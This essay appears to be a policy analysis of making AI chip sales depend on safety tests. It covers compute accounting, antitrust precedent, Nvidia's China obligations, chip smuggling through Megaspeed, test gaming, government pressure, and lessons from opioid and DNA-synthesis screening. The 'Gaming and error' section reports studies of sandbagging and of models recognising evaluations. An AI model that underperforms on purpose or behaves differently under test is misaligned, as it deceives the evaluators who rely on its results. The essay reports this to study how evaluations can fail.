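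The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would then mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose. However, researchers may avoid using the company's production code because publication would reveal it, and their results may then apply less well to its actual models. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design.

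Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that counts any work that improves capability at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Companies would log every job, use AI and human reviewers to classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, and an outside auditor would check the report. These rules make cheating harder, but they could discourage useful safety research that happens to improve a model. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that capability research has no crisp definition.

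To reserve compute for safety research, companies would first have to change how they account for compute. Anthropic states in its filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Outsiders can count a company's safety publications, as *How much of AI labs' research is safety* does by having an AI model classify titles, but this gives a paper that needed ten GPUs the same weight as one that needed ten thousand.

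Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, auditors could not reliably tell whether the company had met a 5% minimum or ignored it. A 25% minimum would be easier to check, but it would give companies more reason to relabel other work as safety research.

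## What safety-based allocation would risk

A supplier that ranks customers by how safely they develop AI has to defend each judgement, possibly in court, whereas one that fills orders by date has little to explain to a customer who has to wait. Ranking by safety also gives the customers who are turned away a reason to get chips some other way.

### Competition law

American law mostly lets a company acting alone choose its customers. Colgate, the soap maker, refused to sell to shops that undercut its suggested prices, and the government prosecuted it. In 1919 the Supreme Court ruled for Colgate, holding that a manufacturer that isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly may decide whom to deal with and announce in advance when it will refuse. By that reasoning, Nvidia could publish a safety test and sell only to developers that pass.

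This is less secure for a company of Nvidia's size. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper that reached almost every family in its town, for refusing advertisers who also bought time on a new local radio station. If developers who also train on Google's TPUs tended to fail Nvidia's safety test, a court might well see the same tactic.

Nvidia would also need help from the server makers that sell many of its chips. In 1960 the Court found that the drug company Parke, Davis & Co. had lost Colgate's protection by getting wholesalers to stop supplying shops that cut its prices. American courts have since become more lenient about agreements between a supplier and its distributors, and usually judge them by their effect on competition. A safety clause in Dell's contract would therefore not be illegal in itself, but Nvidia might have to justify it.

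Rival suppliers that refuse a customer together run a much bigger legal risk. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner that failed to get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It alleged that its competitors influenced the association's tests and that gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that this arrangement, if proved, was illegal however small the victim. If Nvidia, AMD and Google all required a certificate before supplying chips, the certificate would work in nearly the same way.

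The Court relaxed its approach in 1985. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. Otherwise judges have to weigh the harms and benefits. A few small neoclouds could probably agree on a safety test under that ruling, but the leading chip designers control something AI developers need.

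Safety might not be a valid defence under US antitrust law. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs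 say subscribers will get less for their money.

A joint safety test would be harder to challenge than an agreement to slow down, because a developer that passed could go as fast as it liked. But the suit relies largely on one essay and three public replies, so suppliers that openly discussed a joint test could expect to be sued too.

Amodei had already written that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. A waiver for conversations would not cover a joint refusal to supply chips, so suppliers would need a broader one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

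The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors that serve national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Chip suppliers could apply a common test under such an agreement if officials were willing to treat AI safety as national defence. Suppliers could also ask Congress to write the test. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

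European law is stricter with a dominant company acting alone. It forbids the company to abuse its position, for example by treating equivalent customers differently, and the European Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. When the Commission found that Hilti, a maker of nail guns, had obstructed customers who wanted to use other companies' nails, Hilti argued that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 a European court replied that dealing with dangerous products was the job of public authorities, and that a dominant company should not remove them on its own initiative. Nvidia would have a somewhat stronger case, since most of the developers it refused would not be its competitors, but the court could still tell it to take its concerns to a regulator.

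One European case deals directly with rationing. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut its deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyer, by much more than its deliveries to regular customers. The European Commission decided that a dominant supplier had to share scarce oil fairly, but the Court of Justice overturned the decision in 1978 because ABG had been only an occasional customer. A supplier may therefore put its regular customers first, and refusing a regular customer on safety grounds would be riskier than refusing a new one.

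Safety-based allocation could breach conditions that China has placed on Nvidia, which no American statute can lift. The Chinese market regulator attached seven when Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026) lists among them a duty to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and a ban on imposing unreasonable conditions. A single worldwide safety test might satisfy those terms, but probably not if nearly every Chinese developer failed it by refusing to admit foreign auditors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'Secret' Nvidia-China deal for Mellanox reportedly included thousands of GPUs*, Nvidia could apply from April 2026 to end the conditions, but they bind it until the regulator agrees.

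China's antimonopoly regulator has already shown that it will enforce its conditions on Nvidia. *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (Chan, 2025) reports a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken them, which the regulator announced during trade talks between China and the United States. The maximum fine is 10% of the previous year's revenue (Caixin Global, 2025). If that means worldwide revenue, the fine could reach about $41 billion, based on the $411 billion that analysts expect for the current fiscal year. Nvidia can now cite American law when it withholds its best chips from China, but it couldn't do so if it withheld them under a safety test of its own.

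### Evasion

American export controls are the best evidence of what buyers do when a supplier has to refuse them. China has not been able to buy the best accelerators legally since 2022, yet it has obtained a great many. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Customs figures sometimes differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain that way.

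*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of server and cooling power. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the routes, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them because no hardware has to cross a border. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote use of foreign compute at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely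 used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

These figures are all estimates of activity that people are trying to hide, and they measure different things. They still suggest that evasion is large compared with legal supply.

#### Megaspeed

A supplier's own checks can fail, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia's checks raised no red flags when it took on Megaspeed as a customer in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Grunewald reports that Megaspeed later bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

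American prosecutors now allege smuggling as well. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a Chinese businessman allegedly used his companies as a front to make orders for Megaspeed and customers in China look like his own. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder and a sales manager of an American server maker of helping him. They do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement, Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. No court has yet tried the case.

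Accounts differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments say it was June 2025, but Teter recalled ordering the block that October, after Nvidia's team could not finish a physical check at a site in Malaysia (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). Teter also said that Nvidia did not automatically tell all the server makers that sell its chips, and did not tell the US government. A blocked customer could therefore have kept ordering from a server maker that did not know about the block.

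Teter's testimony shows how little a chip designer knows about its chips after a sale. Nvidia often knows who buys from Dell or Supermicro, but it may not know those buyers' customers, and a cloud company's tenants are even harder to identify. Nvidia is introducing a tracking system, with more than 100,000 GPUs enrolled. If its data-centre business brings in about $40,000 in revenue per accelerator, including networking, Nvidia sells around 2.7 million accelerators a quarter, so the enrolled chips equal about 4% of one quarter's sales.

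A developer that failed a safety test could get a significant number of chips through the same routes. At $40,000 per chip, $4.6 billion buys 115,000 H100s. If they were all on one network, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

#### Would developers evade a safety test?

The export-control figures probably overstate how much evasion a safety test would cause. A Chinese company under a ban has no legal way to get the chips, so it will pay any premium for smuggled ones up to what they are worth to it. A developer facing a safety test can get chips legally by passing it. If passing costs $50 million and the developer needs 20,000 chips, smuggling is cheaper only if the premium, including the risk of getting caught, is below $2,500 per chip. Most developers that could pass would therefore take the test.

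The developers tempted to evade the test would then mostly be those that couldn't pass it, or that would have to give up a profitable model to pass. There would be few of them, but they are the developers the test is meant to stop.

They could also change supplier. Chinese chip makers such as Huawei held 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, and Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). The Chinese government has pressed companies to buy domestic chips, so American controls aren't the only cause of the shift. Outside China, a developer that Nvidia refused could turn to AMD, Google or Amazon unless they applied the same test. If they did, the antitrust problem would return, which is the main argument for having a government impose the test.

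### Gaming and error

A developer can also pass a test without becoming any safer. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. American regulators revealed in 2015 that some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

Developers could game a safety test without setting out to cheat. Suppose a developer has to raise its score by 20 points. Each million dollars spent on practising for the test adds five points, while each million spent on making its models safer adds one. Passing would cost $4 million through practice or $20 million through safer models, so the developer has a financial reason to practise. The test would then mainly fail developers who had not prepared for it.

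AI models add a difficulty that cars don't have, because the model itself can behave differently under test. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that developers can prompt or train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while it keeps its general abilities. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model can do better when it recognises a test even if its developer intends no deception.

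A large field experiment suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can reduce gaming. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI safety certification could use the same arrangement, though a model's danger is far harder to remeasure than pollution.

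The terms for selling H200s to China came from a process with the opposite incentives. Teter testified that a senior Commerce Department official asked him to help work out the licence terms. He sent a draft to Chinese buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and passed their edits back to Washington. A congressman asked him about a reported Nvidia proposal to screen customers in detail only on purchases of $1 billion or more, and he could not recall the final figure. He said stricter checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms. Regulators need to know what buyers can comply with, but buyers who help write the requirements will tend to favour ones they already meet.

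#### Refusing the wrong customers

Even an honestly run safety test makes mistakes, and when few developers are unsafe, most of those it fails may be safe. If 100 developers apply and five are unsafe, a test that catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10% of the others would fail four unsafe developers and about nine or ten safe ones. Roughly 70% of its refusals would then be mistakes.

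A second check would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. If both checks had the same error rates, a supplier that refused only developers that failed both would turn away about three of the five unsafe developers and only one sound one. But tests with similar questions tend to produce the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

Reviewers also approve buyers they should reject. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. If officials who can demand documents under threat of prosecution make that mistake, a sales team reviewing safety policies will probably make worse ones.

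Audits also cost small companies more relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid $0.13. Safety audits would probably follow the same pattern, since an auditor has to learn a developer's systems whether the developer has 50 employees or 5,000. Exempting developers below a compute threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed for cloud checks, would spare the smallest ones, but a growing company that crossed the threshold would suddenly have to pay for an audit designed for its largest rivals.

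### Misuse of power

Whoever runs a safety test gains power over AI companies, and every plausible candidate has other interests. Nvidia, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. During a shortage, it can refuse a developer and sell the chips to the next customer, so it would lose few sales and the effect on its investments would matter more. If a failed test cut the value of a $10 billion stake in a company by a fifth, Nvidia would lose $2 billion by failing that company but nothing by failing a rival in which it had no stake.

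Nvidia would also have no power over some of the developers it might worry about most. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so a strict safety test by Nvidia would burden Google's competitors but not Google. Cloud providers are no better placed to apply such a test, since several own stakes in AI labs or compete with them.

Personal ties can also bias decisions. Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. After Singapore authorities detained her, Teter contacted American officials about their investigation. Congressmen asked Teter whether Huang had wanted this as a favour to her, and he answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter also testified that Huang accepted the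 decision to block Megaspeed without resistance, so there is no evidence here that the relationship won Megaspeed more chips.

It is still unclear who at Nvidia would have stopped it. Teter said several departments shared responsibility for export control, whereas Huang had testified that Teter was mainly in charge. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), the two chairmen questioned whether Nvidia had maintained basic compliance systems. Nvidia is a poor choice to run a voluntary safety test if it cannot name the person responsible for a legal duty.

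#### Governments

A government usually owns no shares in the developers it judges, but it wants many other things from them. Export controls exist to protect national security, yet US officials have used the need for a licence to seek money. In 2025 the Trump administration expected Nvidia to hand over 15% of its revenue from certain H20 sales to China. Teter said Nvidia declined to pay without a legal requirement. For the H200, the president considered taking 5% to 25%, according to AsiaOne, and the government eventually imposed a 25% tariff.

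The clearest warning for AI developers came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Later that year, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

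The order against Anthropic concerned existing models, but it shows how quickly a government can act through export law. Officials removed the company's best products from the market for nearly three weeks without needing a new statute. A rule that tied chip deliveries to safety would give them a second means of pressure that is harder for the public to see. Users notice at once when a model disappears, but if a developer's chips arrive a quarter late, outsiders can't tell whether officials were worried about its models, disliked its politics or were just slow.

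Sudden policy changes make this worse, because a developer can't plan for a safety condition that might change without warning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties", but gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials.

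Supporters of safety conditions can reply that governments already have this power and use it without any safety test. A law that set out the test, required written reasons and allowed appeals to a court would limit officials more than the present arrangement does. That is a good argument for writing such a law, but a weak one for giving officials wider discretion in the hope that the law will follow.

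### Fading leverage

The more a customer gains from being supplied at the list price, the stronger its incentive to accept a voluntary condition. This gain, called the scarcity rent, shrinks as a shortage eases. Prices for multi-year GPU leases fell by 30% to 40% within weeks in November 2026, so a condition that worked in October could have failed by December.

A glut would also weaken the supplier's incentive to enforce safety conditions, because it would need every customer it could find. Nvidia spent part of 2026 financing small clouds that could not otherwise afford its chips, and a company doing that is unlikely to turn buyers away over their safety practices. Safety conditions would therefore be weakest when careless developers could get compute most cheaply.

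Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a refused developer needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is nearly within reach of a customer that books AWS's largest block of H100s for six months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a far lower price than its American competitors while short of the best chips.

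Chips still matter as training becomes more efficient, because the leading developers use the same improvements and want all the compute they can get. But a refusal delays a developer more than it stops one. A delay can be useful if others use the time to prepare. However, a condition with a fixed compute threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless officials kept lowering it.

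A long contract can keep a safety condition in force through a chip glut. A developer that signed a five-year lease with a safety clause in mid-2026 would still have to honour the clause in 2030, whatever chips cost by then. Suppliers that want such clauses have to ask for them while customers are desperate for chips, and must not trade them away when customers ask to renegotiate. A legal requirement lasts longer because it doesn't depend on price.

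Chatham House recommends combining several controls, including compute thresholds, checks on cloud users, and limits on access to models, because evading all of them at once is much harder. It also warns that shifts in US policy are pushing allied countries to build AI infrastructure they control. Those that succeed will have less reason to accept American conditions.

### Suppliers that already police their buyers

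Two other industries have long relied on suppliers to screen their customers. In both, suppliers at first let almost everything through, and in one they later refused people who needed the product.

#### Opioids

American drug distributors, which supply pharmacies, must by law watch for suspicious orders of opioids and other controlled drugs and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart from the normal pattern.

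For years this achieved very little. A congressional investigation found in 2018 that McKesson, one of the three largest drug distributors, had a policy of reviewing pharmacies that bought more than 8,000 hydrocodone pills a month. But in 2007 McKesson shipped an average of 9,650 a day to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The company paid a penalty in 2008 and promised to improve. The Justice Department later found that over the next five years McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson agreed to pay $150 million in 2017.

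Opioid distributors earned money on every order, and each saw only its own sales, so a pharmacy could split its purchases among several. In 2021 the three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle lawsuits by states and local governments. The settlement also requires them to send their data to an independent clearing house, which can add up each pharmacy's purchases. Cloud providers could use a similar clearing house to catch a developer that splits a training run among them.

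Tighter controls then hurt patients. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that pharmacies were struggling to get drugs for addiction, anxiety and attention disorders because distributors had cut off or limited their orders. Pharmacists often could not find out their limits, because a pharmacy that knew its limit could order just below it. A published safety test avoids this secrecy but is easier to game.

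The effect on addiction treatment had begun earlier. Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) telephoned 921 pharmacies in counties with many overdoses, and about one in five said they would not dispense buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. The calls could not establish why, but Cooper and colleagues (2020) interviewed pharmacists in Appalachian Kentucky, some of whom limited the drug because they believed that distributors and the DEA capped their opioid purchases. A rule meant to reduce overdoses probably kept some people from getting a medicine that prevents them.

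Chip suppliers can vet their customers more thoroughly than drug distributors can. The United States has around 60,000 pharmacies, and a distributor has to judge most of them by the quantities they order. Only a few dozen companies in the world can afford to train the largest models, so a supplier could examine each one and talk to its staff before refusing it.

#### Synthetic DNA

In most countries, companies that make DNA to order screen it voluntarily to keep people from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check both the sequence and the customer and say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity.

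Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested the screening by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using a false name and simple disguises for the sequences. Thirty-six suppliers sent the fragments. The screening could stop careless buyers but not determined ones, and suppliers outside the consortium had no duty to screen.

AI has since made evasion easier. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins to keep their function but no longer resemble the originals, and found that commercial screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers warned the industry before publishing, so suppliers could fix the weakness before most attackers learned of it. A body that ran safety tests for AI developers would need a similar arrangement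 for reporting ways to cheat.

Customer screening burdens legitimate users less here than it does with opioids, because most buyers work for universities or companies that a supplier can verify in minutes. Independent scientists and community laboratories have more trouble, since the large suppliers generally won't ship to home addresses or to people without an institution. In AI, independent researchers and new start-ups would have similar trouble, because however careful they are, they have no track record for a supplier to check.
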